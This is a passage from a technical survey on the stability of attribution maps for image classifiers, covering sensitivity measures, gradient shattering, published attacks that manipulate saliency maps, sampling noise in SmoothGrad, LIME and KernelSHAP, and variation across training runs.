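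Relative changes remove the effect of the map's overall scale, but they cause problems for images. A map value that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, so it outweighs one that rises from 1 to 2. If a map value is exactly 0, as in much of a Grad-CAM map, the numerator is undefined. The division by $x$ also fails for pixels with value 0, which are black or white depending on the encoding. Agarwal and colleagues tested their measures on three datasets of credit, court and census records, where these problems are easier to avoid than in photographs.

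These ratios are still the usual way to measure input-level stability, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews both kinds. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) uses the word differently, calling an attribution stable if the prediction stays the same when one adds a few more features to those the attribution selects.

### Where the gradient jumps

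The gradient of a ReLU network is constant as long as no unit switches on or off. When a unit switches, the gradient jumps, although the logit changes continuously.

Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a function of two pixels, $a$ and $b$. For $a \geq b$, let $n$ be the difference $a - b$ rounded down to a whole number. The function is

$$f(a, b) = \begin{cases} a - n/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is even} \\ b + (n+1)/2 & \text{if } n \text{ is odd} \end{cases}$$

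At (20, 11.9) the difference is 8.1, so $n = 8$ and the output is 20 − 4 = 16. This piece depends only on $a$, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the difference is 7.9, so $n = 7$, the output is 12.1 + 4 = 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The output rises by 0.1, while all the importance moves from the first pixel to the second.

As $b$ increases further, the output alternates between staying flat for one unit and rising for the next. Raising $b$ from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18, even though the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero at 11.9.

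The two gradients are 1.41 apart and the images 0.2 apart, so their Lipschitz ratio is about 7. If we choose images 0.002 apart on either side of the border, the ratio is about 700, and it has no upper limit. Max-sensitivity remains 1.41, which is why Yeh and colleagues prefer it for ReLU networks. (Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise also makes the ratio finite, with a limit that *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows to be independent of the number of pixels.)

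The Integrated Gradients map barely changes across this border. With a baseline of (0, 0), it is (10.12, 5.88) at the first point and (10.13, 5.97) at the second, because the line from the baseline crosses many pieces and the last one contributes little. In Yeh and colleagues' ImageNet results, Integrated Gradients had a much smaller advantage over gradient times input, with a max-sensitivity of 0.93 against 1.16.

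### Depth and skip connections

Deep networks have many more borders than this toy function. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient varies in untrained ReLU networks. They began with networks with a single number as input and 200 units per layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

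They explain this by counting active units. For two typical inputs, half the units in a layer are active for each input, but only a quarter are active for both. With the usual initial weights, the average squared gradient stays the same from layer to layer while the part that the two gradients share halves. After $L$ layers the correlation between the gradients is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the loss of correlation. An unchanged copy of the signal passes each layer, so the shared part grows by a factor of 1 + ½ and the average square by 1 + 1. The correlation is therefore multiplied by ¾ at each layer instead of ½. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, makes the correlation fall much more slowly, to about $1/\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ layers. For 24 layers, these formulas give correlations of about 0.00000006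 for a plain network, 0.001 with skip connections and 0.2 with both.

These numbers don't apply directly to saliency maps of trained classifiers. Balduzzi and colleagues derived them for random weights, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. They also assumed that the two inputs share only half of their active units, whereas two nearly identical photographs share far more. Still, the result suggests that the architecture affects how stable gradient maps are, so differences between the maps of a plain network and a ResNet may partly come from the skip connections.

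### Curvature times radius

If the network is smooth, its gradient can't jump, and we can limit how fast it changes. Let $H$ be the Hessian and $L$ (no longer the number of layers) the largest curvature in any direction within the radius. Adding up the changes in the gradient on the line from $x$ to $x + \delta$ gives

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta \; dt$$

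Multiplying by $H$ makes $\delta$ at most $L$ times longer, so

$$\|\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \;\leq\; L\,\|\delta\| \;\leq\; L\,r$$

The max-sensitivity of the raw gradient is therefore at most the curvature $L$ times the radius $r$. The same $L$ limits the gradient's infidelity, so a network with low curvature has gradient maps that are both more stable and more accurate. If the radius limits the change in each pixel separately, as in Yeh and colleagues' experiments, $\|\delta\|$ can reach $r\sqrt{d}$, which is 388 times $r$ for a colour photograph with $d = 150{,}528$ values.

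The softplus function, a smooth version of ReLU, shows how the bound behaves near a kink:

$$\sigma_\beta(v) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\big(1 + e^{\beta v}\big)$$

Its slope rises from 0 to 1, and its curvature is greatest at $v = 0$, where it equals $\beta/4$. A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper, and ReLU is the limit of infinite $\beta$. With $\beta = 10$ and a radius of 0.1 around the bend, the bound is 0.25, close to the largest actual change in slope, 0.23. The bound is of little use for sharp bends because it far exceeds the actual change. With $\beta = 1{,}000$ and the same radius, the bound is 25, but the slope changes by at most 0.5.

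Yeh and colleagues also give a formula for $L$ in softplus networks, based on the squared norms of the weight matrices, but its value can be too small. For the two-layer network $\sigma_1(\tfrac12\,\sigma_1(\tfrac12 x))$, the formula gives at most 0.016, while the curvature at $x = 0$ is already 0.022.

### Attacks on the map

An attacker can look for these changes deliberately. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, set out to change the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same and changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. They used three goals:

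- lower the importance of the pixels that originally ranked highest;
- move the map's centre of mass as far as possible;
- concentrate the importance in a region that the attacker has chosen.

Each attack took 300 small steps. At each step, it computed whether to raise or lower each pixel to get closer to the goal, then changed all pixels by the same fixed amount. Computing these directions requires the gradient of a gradient, which is zero in a ReLU network except at the kinks. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with softplus units and found that the resulting attacks also worked on the original network.

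Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network relative to a baseline. They used a SqueezeNet for ImageNet, tested on 512 correctly classified photographs, and a smaller network for CIFAR-10. All three methods were vulnerable. In their examples with $\varepsilon = 8$, about 3% of the brightness range, the highlighted area moved from the object to parts of the picture that no person would consider relevant. They divided each map by its sum beforehand, so the attacks had to change the relative values within the map, not just its scale.

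Keeping the predicted class is a weak condition, because the probability of that class may still fall from 0.99 to 0.5 during an attack, and a faithful map might then have good reason to change. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) showed that the map can change drastically even when the network's output stays constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. An attacker who moves the image along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient turns wherever the surface bends. With two pixels, the surface is a contour line. If the contour is a circle of radius 1, moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by about 6 degrees. If the radius is 0.1, the same step turns it by about 57 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues prove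 that the change in the attribution map is at most a constant times the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled along it. That distance can be much longer than the straight-line distance between the two images, so nearly identical images can have very different maps. The curvature is infinite at a ReLU kink, and replacing ReLU with softplus lowers it.

A year later, *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed that changing the network can manipulate maps even when the image stays the same. Real photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the network's behaviour outside that part can change without affecting any prediction on real data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in a dataset and the logit is $x_1 + x_2$. Adding $10(x_1 - x_2)$ to the logit changes no output on the dataset, but it changes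 the gradient map from (1, 1) to (11, −9). In 2026, Sarpong and Commey described manipulation with negligible changes to the prediction as well documented.

### Why 50 random images miss the worst case

An attack searches for the small change to the image that alters the map most, whereas Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from 50 images sampled at random near the original. The largest of those 50 values cannot exceed the true maximum, and because an image has 150,528 pixel values, it may be far below it.

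Suppose the map changes only when the image moves along one pattern, spread evenly over all the values. An attacker who moves every value by $r$ in the direction that fits the pattern moves the image $388\,r$ along it. In a random image, about half the values move the wrong way, so the movements nearly cancel. The typical movement along the pattern is $0.58\,r$, and the largest among 50 random images is about $1.4\,r$, so the estimate from those images is about 270 times too low. Drawing 5,000 images raises the largest movement only to about $2.2\,r$.

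At the other extreme, the map might be equally sensitive in every direction. A random image would then produce 58% of the largest change, and a few draws would be enough to estimate that change. Real networks lie between these cases, and we can't tell where from the random estimate alone.

For maps of length 1, the score can't exceed 2, which also limits the error. The score of 1.16 for gradient times input on ImageNet can't be more than 1.7 times too low, but the Square map's 0.24 on MNIST could be up to eight times too low. The low scores, which make a method look good, are therefore the least certain. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reduce the problem by searching for the maximum with an optimiser instead of drawing images at random. They limited it to 200 map computations per image (40 for LIME and SHAP), which is still very few for a photograph.

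The radius also matters. If pixels run from 0 to 1, random changes of up to 0.1 have a standard deviation of about 15 of the 256 brightness levels, which is visible as grain. Ghorbani and colleagues kept their attacks within 8 levels. A max-sensitivity score is therefore a better measure of the typical response to moderate noise than of the worst response to an invisible change.

### Flips, rotations and colour changes

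The changes that photographs usually undergo don't resemble random noise or an attack. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) argue in *COSE* that noisy images lie outside the training data, so any expectation about how their maps should behave is hard to justify. They instead flip, rotate and shift the image or change its contrast, brightness, colour or sharpness. They use the same changes during training so that the network learns to ignore them.

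If the predicted class stays the same, the map should stay the same too, after one reverses any flip or rotation. Consistency is the average similarity of the two maps in these cases. If the predicted class changes, either because of the transformation or because the maps come from an earlier stage of training, the map should change as well. Sensitivity, which here is something desirable, is the average dissimilarity in those cases. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

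$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

Daroya and colleagues compared seven methods on five datasets, using two convolutional networks and two transformers with several kinds of pretraining.

| Method | Overall COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66% |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 63.23% |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33% |
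| LIME | 60.11% |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94% |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 54.73% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59% |

Grad-CAM's lead is small and depends on the data. On a dataset of 200 bird species, it scored 44.01% with a ResNet-50, against 60.05% for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas can't show the small details that distinguish one species from another. These coarse maps probably make Grad-CAM more consistent elsewhere, because a small shift barely changes a large highlighted area but can move every line in a fine map.

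The similarity measure, SSIM, compares the means, variances and covariance of two maps and adds small constants to avoid division by zero. With the constants that Daroya and colleagues give, two unrelated maps with equal means have a similarity of 0.75 if their variance is 0.005, and 0.23 if it is 0.05. So maps with few bright pixels could look consistent when they aren't. The usual version of SSIM squares the constants first, which makes this effect much smaller.

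The requirement that the map change when the prediction changes is also debatable. In one of the paper's examples, the network classifies a transformed photograph of a flamingo as an ibis. If the network used the bird's neck and beak for both predictions, a faithful map would highlight them in both images, and COSE would count this as a fault.

### When should a faithful map change?

A constant map gets a perfect score of zero for max-sensitivity and for the Lipschitz ratio. It also gets zero for all three relative measures, because their numerator is the change in the map. COSE avoids this because a map that never changes has zero sensitivity, which lowers its COSE score.

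The relative measures address another objection, that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two rings of points. Moving some points slightly left the predicted class unchanged but made the hidden-layer activations resemble those of the other class. They argue that the explanation should differ in such cases, and dividing by the change in the hidden layer allows for this. However, changes in a hidden layer may cancel before they reach the output, and the measure would then discount instability unrelated to the prediction.

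Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one image and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the photographs needs the features that the network uses consistently, so the map may have to be even more stable than the network.

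How well the gradient describes the staircase function depends on the size of the change in the image. If neither pixel changes by more than 0.04, the gradient (1, 0) is exactly right at (20, 11.9), and so is (0, 1) at (20, 12.1). The map has to differ between the two points because the function behaves differently there. But if $b$ rises by 4, the output rises by 2 from either point. The first gradient predicts a rise of 0 and the second a rise of 4, so both have a squared error of 4.

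Yeh and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $A$ be the largest average difference between the output changes that the map predicts at $x$ and at a neighbour within the radius. Let $B$ be the largest difference between the outputs themselves, and $B'$ the same difference after the perturbation. The true output changes at the two images can't differ by more than $B + B'$. If the predictions differ by more than that, the two errors must make up the rest, and at least one of them accounts for half of it. If $A$ is larger than $B + B'$, this gives

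$$\max_{\|u\| \leq r} \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x + u) \;\geq\; \left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2$$

In the example with a rise of 4 and a radius of 0.2, $A$ is 4 and both $B$ and $B'$ are 0.2. Some image within the radius must therefore have an infidelity of at least 3.24, and the actual value is 4. For perturbations of 0.04, $A$ is at most 0.04, and the theorem gives no bound.

A map that is much more sensitive than its function must therefore have high infidelity at the image or at a nearby one. A high max-sensitivity score isn't enough to establish this. Yeh and colleagues suggest max-sensitivity as an approximation for $A$, but their derivation shows only that $A$ is at most the max-sensitivity of the raw map times the average length of the perturbation. If the map changes in ways that the perturbations never test, $A$ can be zero while max-sensitivity is high. Scaling the maps to length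 1 also removes the units that $A$ needs. One can instead compute $A$ directly from the raw map and the perturbations used for infidelity.

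## How much of a map depends on random sampling, settings and the training run?

An attribution map can also change when the image stays the same. Running LIME twice gives two different maps because LIME hides random combinations of regions. Integrated Gradients involves no randomness, but the software approximates an integral with a finite sum, which leaves a numerical error. Maps can also vary with settings the user chooses, such as the patch size for occlusion, and with the training run, because the same training procedure can produce many different networks.

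More computation reduces the errors from random sampling and from the finite sum. It doesn't determine which patch size to use, because a larger patch changes what the map measures, and it doesn't change which network the training run produced.

### Averages of random draws

SmoothGrad, RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP all estimate a fixed quantity from random draws. If single draws have a standard deviation of $s$, the average of $n$ independent draws has a standard error of

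$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Suppose that the gradients of SmoothGrad's noisy copies have a standard deviation ten times their mean at every pixel. The last column gives the approximate cosine similarity of two maps of the same image made with different noise.

| Noisy copies | Error relative to the mean | Similarity of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
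| 50 | 1.4 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 800 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The factor of ten is an illustration, but measured differences are also large. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies when they judged by eye. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100 to 800 copies on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. The average similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was 0.79 for a ResNet-50 and 0.64 for a GoogLeNet. These differences are sampling error because all the maps estimate the same average, although *SAM* treats the number of copies as a setting.

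Sampling error also raises infidelity. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad has the lowest possible infidelity for Gaussian perturbations of the same $\sigma$. In the example, 100 copies add an error vector as long as the true map, which raises the average raw score to $D$, the score of a blank map. With 50 copies, the map scores worse than a blank one. Even after optimal scaling, the map from 100 copies achieves only about half of the possible improvement over $D$. SmoothGrad may therefore score poorly just because the software drew too few samples.

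The version of SmoothGrad that averages absolute values converges with far fewer samples, but to the mean absolute gradient instead of the mean gradient. For Gaussian draws with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, it converges to about 8, almost the same value as if the mean were 0. Two runs then agree closely, but the map mostly reflects how much the gradient varies.

RISE has an additional source of noise because it divides by the expected mask value, $\mathbb{E}[M]$, rather than by each pixel's actual average. Suppose each mask shows a given pixel with probability ½, and the class probability is 0.9 whatever the mask hides. Every pixel should get 0.9. But each mask contributes either 0 or 1.8, so the standard error with 1,000 masks is 0.028, and pixels that happened to be visible more often look more important. Neighbouring pixels tend to be visible together, so the errors form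 blotches that resemble meaningful regions. Dividing by each pixel's actual average mask value removes the error in this example.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear regression, and their sampling error comes from interactions between regions, which a linear model can't represent. If every region contributed independently, the regression could recover the contributions from about as many random images as there are regions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran the method 250 times on one prediction from a census dataset and found that nearly all of the squared error was variance rather than bias, which is the same in every run. They prove that the variance of a modified version falls as $1/n$ and expect the same of the original, which had lower variance in their tests.

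Covert and Lee also recommend pairing each random image with its complement, in which the hidden and visible regions trade places. For a joint effect of regions $a$ and $b$, the outputs of the two images differ in proportion to

$$z_a z_b - (1 - z_a)(1 - z_b) = z_a + z_b - 1$$

which is linear. KernelSHAP requires the contributions to add up to the total change, and with paired images this makes the fit depend only on such differences. Joint effects of two regions then cause no sampling error, though larger groups still can. Pairing costs nothing extra per classifier run, so there is little reason not to use it.

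Bansal and colleagues tested LIME with 50 regions and five random seeds. Maps from different seeds had an average SSIM of only 0.59 for the GoogLeNet and 0.56 for the ResNet. Because the region outlines were the same in every run, the heatmaps can look more alike than their values are.

Infidelity is an average over random perturbations, and even with 1,000 of them, scores 5% apart are hard to distinguish if each map is tested on a different set. It is better to use the same perturbations for both maps and average the difference between their squared errors. Much of the error comes from the network's curvature and is the same for both maps, so its square cancels in the difference. Using more perturbations doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of photographs. If the standard deviation of scores between images equals their mean, the mean over 50 images has a standard error of 14%.

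### Step counts in Integrated Gradients

With $m$ steps, the software approximates Integrated Gradients by

$$A_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, has an exact attribution of 1 at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0. Five steps evaluate the gradient at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, so its average is 0.4 and the result is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With 51 steps the result is 0.98, and with 501 it is 0.998. The error from such a jump in the gradient falls as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of steps, so ten times as many steps make it ten times smaller. Ten times as many random draws reduce sampling error by a factor of only 3.2. Where the gradient changes smoothly, placing the points better makes the error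 fall even faster.

Completeness can be used to check whether $m$ is large enough. In the example, the attributions add up to 0.8 instead of 1 with five steps, so the user should increase $m$. The check is most useful when the output rises within a short part of the path, as a probability often does. If a probability rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate over 2% of the path, 20 steps will usually miss that part and give a total of 0. If one step falls within it, the total is 2.5. With 100 steps, the total is about right.

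A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual values are correct, because errors can cancel. For $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ at (2, 2), with the same $f$, the exact map is (1, −1), but five steps give (0.8, −0.8). Both maps add up to 0, so the error can't be detected from the total. Comparing the five-step map with one from twice as many steps would reveal the error.

### Patch sizes, blur and noise

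Bansal and colleagues varied the settings of several methods on an ordinary ImageNet GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and on adversarially trained versions of both, marked R below. Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. One method, Meaningful Perturbation, starts from a random mask and searches for the smallest area that removes the class score when blurred. The supplement to *SAM* lists the average SSIM between maps. The last column gives the average insertion score for the ordinary ResNet, with the average standard deviation for a single image.

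| Method and what varied | GoogLeNet | GoogLeNet-R | ResNet | ResNet-R | Insertion, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Occlusion, patches of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Occlusion, patches of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
| LIME, random seed | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
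| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Varying the patch size over the wide range changes the insertion score of a typical photograph by 0.15, more than the 0.10 difference between LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. A comparison of methods can therefore depend on the patch size the experimenter chose. Even a change of one pixel affects localisation, which tests whether the map finds the object. The standard deviation of the localisation error was 0.09 for the GoogLeNet and 0.12 for the ResNet, about a quarter of the average error.

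Two pictures of a tennis ball on a black background show why patch size matters for occlusion. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps because they hid too little of the ball to affect the classifier. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. In both cases, the map correctly records what happens when a patch of that size covers each part of the image. Blank maps resemble each other, which may have raised some of the SSIM values for occlusion.

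Taking more samples also can't determine which noise scale to use in SmoothGrad. The number of iterations in Meaningful Perturbation is partly a setting and partly a source of numerical error. On one photograph, the search for the adversarially trained ResNet settled after about 10 iterations, while the map for the ordinary ResNet was still changing after 300, the default. The ordinary ResNet's map looked stable at iteration 409 and noisy again at 449, so running the search longer wouldn't necessarily help.

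Papers usually report accuracy averaged over a dataset, which hides much of the variation. For LIME on the ResNet, a new seed changes a single photograph's insertion score by about 0.04, up for some photographs and down for others. If these changes are independent, the average over 1,735 photographs moves by only 0.04/√1,735, or about 0.001. Changing the number of regions shifts many scores in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove the effect. Bansal and colleagues found that the number of regions changed the average insertion score about 130 times as much as the seed did. The seed can still matter to a user who looks at a single map.

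Across the tested settings and accuracy measures, scores varied 2.4 times less for the adversarially trained networks. Their gradients change less between noisy copies of an image, so SmoothGrad needs fewer copies. The advantage was smaller for LIME, and the ordinary ResNet had more consistent maps for occlusion with the wide range of patches. Bansal and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks are robust to changes in individual pixels but not to the removal of whole patches. Adversarial training also lowered the ResNet's classification accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3%.

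Smoothing can make an ordinary network's maps look more like those of an adversarially trained one. For two ResNets, one trained each way, the plain gradient maps had an average SSIM of 0.239. Using Guided Backpropagation instead of the plain gradient for the ordinary network raised this to 0.377. SmoothGrad also made the maps more alike as it averaged over more noisy copies of the image. Similar heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that two networks work in the same way.

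### Retraining the same network

To measure the effect of the training run, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained the same architecture 30 times with different initial weights and a different order of the training images. One set consisted of ResNet18 networks for Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and their accuracies lay between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the average map $\mu$ over the 30 networks and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two:

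$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the part of the map that differs between networks is larger than the part they share. These are the averages for Imagenette:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| SmoothGrad (applied to Integrated Gradients) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
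| DeepLIFT | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

A ratio of 0.59 implies that the gradient maps of two networks typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. For SHAP, the ratio is not far above 0.18, the value that noise centred on zero would give with 30 networks.

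Only Grad-CAM has a ratio above 1, but the test favors it because its maps are never negative. If every network produced random values between 0 and 1, the average at each pixel would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, for a ratio of 1.73. Only last-layer Grad-CAM on the two ResNets is clearly above this. Grad-CAM is below it on VGG19 and at the intermediate layer of all three networks. Woerl and colleagues also inspected the maps and found that those from the last layer varied less than the others, though some still differed enough to suggest different interpretations.

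The low ratios for LIME and SHAP may partly reflect random sampling. Woerl and colleagues define an attribution method as a deterministic function of the network and the image, so any randomness inside the method is included in $\sigma$. One could measure the sampling variance by running the method several times on one network, and then subtract it.

Fixing the initial weights while leaving the other randomness in place raised the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83. The noise variance relative to the signal fell by about 30%, so most of the noise comes from the order of the training images and other random choices during training. In experiments on small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while adding layers or using ReLU units lowered it.

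The similarity between maps from different networks can depend strongly on the dataset. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks for each of two image datasets and compared their gradient maps. For microscope images of colon tissue, maps of the same image from different networks had an average SSIM of 0.82, while maps of different images from the same network averaged 0.18. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, maps of the same image from different networks were less similar (0.25) than maps of different images from the same network (0.50). The Pearson correlation was 0.61 in both Fashion-MNIST comparisons, so the result also depends on the similarity measure. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, likewise found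 that the choice of metric matters when comparing explanations of equally accurate models.

### Vision transformers

Woerl and colleagues left vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, for future work. The closest recent evidence concerns a different kind of map, produced by patch decoding. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for every patch, and patch decoding applies the final classification layer to each of these tokens to get a class score per patch. During training, many vision transformers apply that layer only to a separate token that represents the whole image.

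Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured how often patches on the object scored higher on average than those on the background. This was true of 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16, but only 6.4% for a network with the same architecture trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The second network still classified well. In controlled experiments, the researchers found that the task and the data affected only how likely a training run was to produce maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. They also proved that a one-layer toy transformer can implement the best possible classification rule in infinitely many ways, some of which highlight the object and others the background.

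Neither these results nor comparisons of model sizes show how much gradient maps vary between training runs of a transformer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) includes pretrained transformers of two sizes, but comparing one network of each size can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the training run.

### Unreliable maps or different evidence?

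Equally accurate networks can have different maps because the maps are unreliable or because the networks use different parts of the image.

Suppose again that two pixels always have the same value in the data. One network has the logit $2x_1$ and another has $2x_2$. They give the same output for every real image, but their gradient maps are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each map is right for its own network, because blanking out the first pixel changes only the first network's output.

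Now take two networks with a single input and the logits

$$x + 0.01 \sin(1000x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x - 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.02, but their gradients at $x = 0$ are 11 and −9. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises both outputs by about 0.1, while the gradients predict a rise of 1.1 and a fall of 0.9. Both maps are therefore misleading about how the networks behave at this scale.

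Black and colleagues favour the view that the networks reach their predictions in different ways. They prove that for any two-class classifier, there is another that predicts the same labels but has almost any chosen gradient, except close to the decision boundary. The proof takes an unrelated function with the desired gradient and shifts it up or down in each region until its sign gives the right label. Labels therefore don't determine gradients, but training might never produce the constructed classifier. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient maps are wrong, because the constructed classifier's gradient correctly describes its own output.

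Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, provide some evidence that retrained networks differ. They trained sets of 100 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the initial weights, the order of the data, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), or all three. Accuracy hardly varied within a set, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two networks of similar accuracy predicted different classes. An image counts even if only one network differs from the rest, so typical pairs disagree much less often. They compared maps only where two networks predicted the same class, and they caution that a small overlap between two maps' most important pixels isn't conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

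These comparisons between maps cannot show whether the maps differ because the networks do, unless the networks are tested too. One could score each network's map on both networks, using perturbations of the size that matters to the user. If a network's own map predicts its output better than the other network's map does, at least part of the difference between the maps reflects a real difference between the networks. In the example with two identical pixels, each map predicts the effect of removing a pixel perfectly for its own network and badly for the other. In the example with the sine waves, neither map predicts the output of either network when $x$ changes by 0.1.

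How much differences between training runs matter depends on what the map is for, as with changes in the image. An engineer auditing one deployed network needs that network's map. Woerl and colleagues instead consider a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which visible features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. For that researcher, a feature that appears in the map of only one training run is weak evidence about tumours. Woerl and colleagues conclude that the maps must sometimes be incomplete, though the variation doesn't prove them wrong.

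### Averaging over networks

Averaging the maps of $n$ independently trained networks multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{n}$, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. Black and colleagues found that averaged maps agreed more closely as they included more networks. The average estimates what networks with this architecture, training procedure and dataset have in common. It doesn't remove influences they all share, such as a bias in the photographs or the limits of the attribution method.

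Averaging the gradient maps of several networks gives the gradient map of an ensemble that averages their logits, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values have the same property if every network uses the same baseline. Grad-CAM doesn't, because it discards negative values separately for each network. An averaged map can be faithful to the ensemble without describing any one of its members. If half the networks recognise a bird by its beak and the other half by its feet, the average highlights both, although no network uses both.

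Conclusions about whole regions and many images may be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) compares networks through correlations between region-level attributions. These correlations stayed stable across training seeds for a ResNet50 and an InceptionV3, though individual maps can vary. For single images, Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing the standard deviation across networks with the averaged map, or the share of networks that rank each pixel among the most important. In the bird example, the beak and the feet would each be important in only half of the networks, which the averaged heatmap alone wouldn't show.

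## Does smoothing a map make it more faithful, or only more stable?

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradient maps over noisy copies of one image. The result is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's average output under noise. Similarly, averaging the gradient maps of several networks gives the map of their ensemble. Whether smoothing makes a map more faithful therefore depends on how closely the network's average output under noise follows its original output over the image changes that matter to the user.

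### The gradient of a noise-averaged model

Let $f_\sigma$ be the average output when we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The second equation holds for the same reason as with ensembles, and its right side is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples. With $n$ fixed noise patterns, the map is the exact gradient of the average output over the $n$ noisy copies of the input.

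This identity holds only for ordinary signed gradients of a single output. Smoothed Guided Backpropagation isn't the gradient of the averaged model, because Guided Backpropagation values aren't derivatives. Averaging absolute gradients also breaks the identity. For $f(x) = -x$, SmoothGrad gives −1 at every noise scale, while the average absolute gradient is 1, which would wrongly imply that the output rises with $x$.

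### A straight line with a ripple

Take a classifier with one pixel and the output

$$f(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

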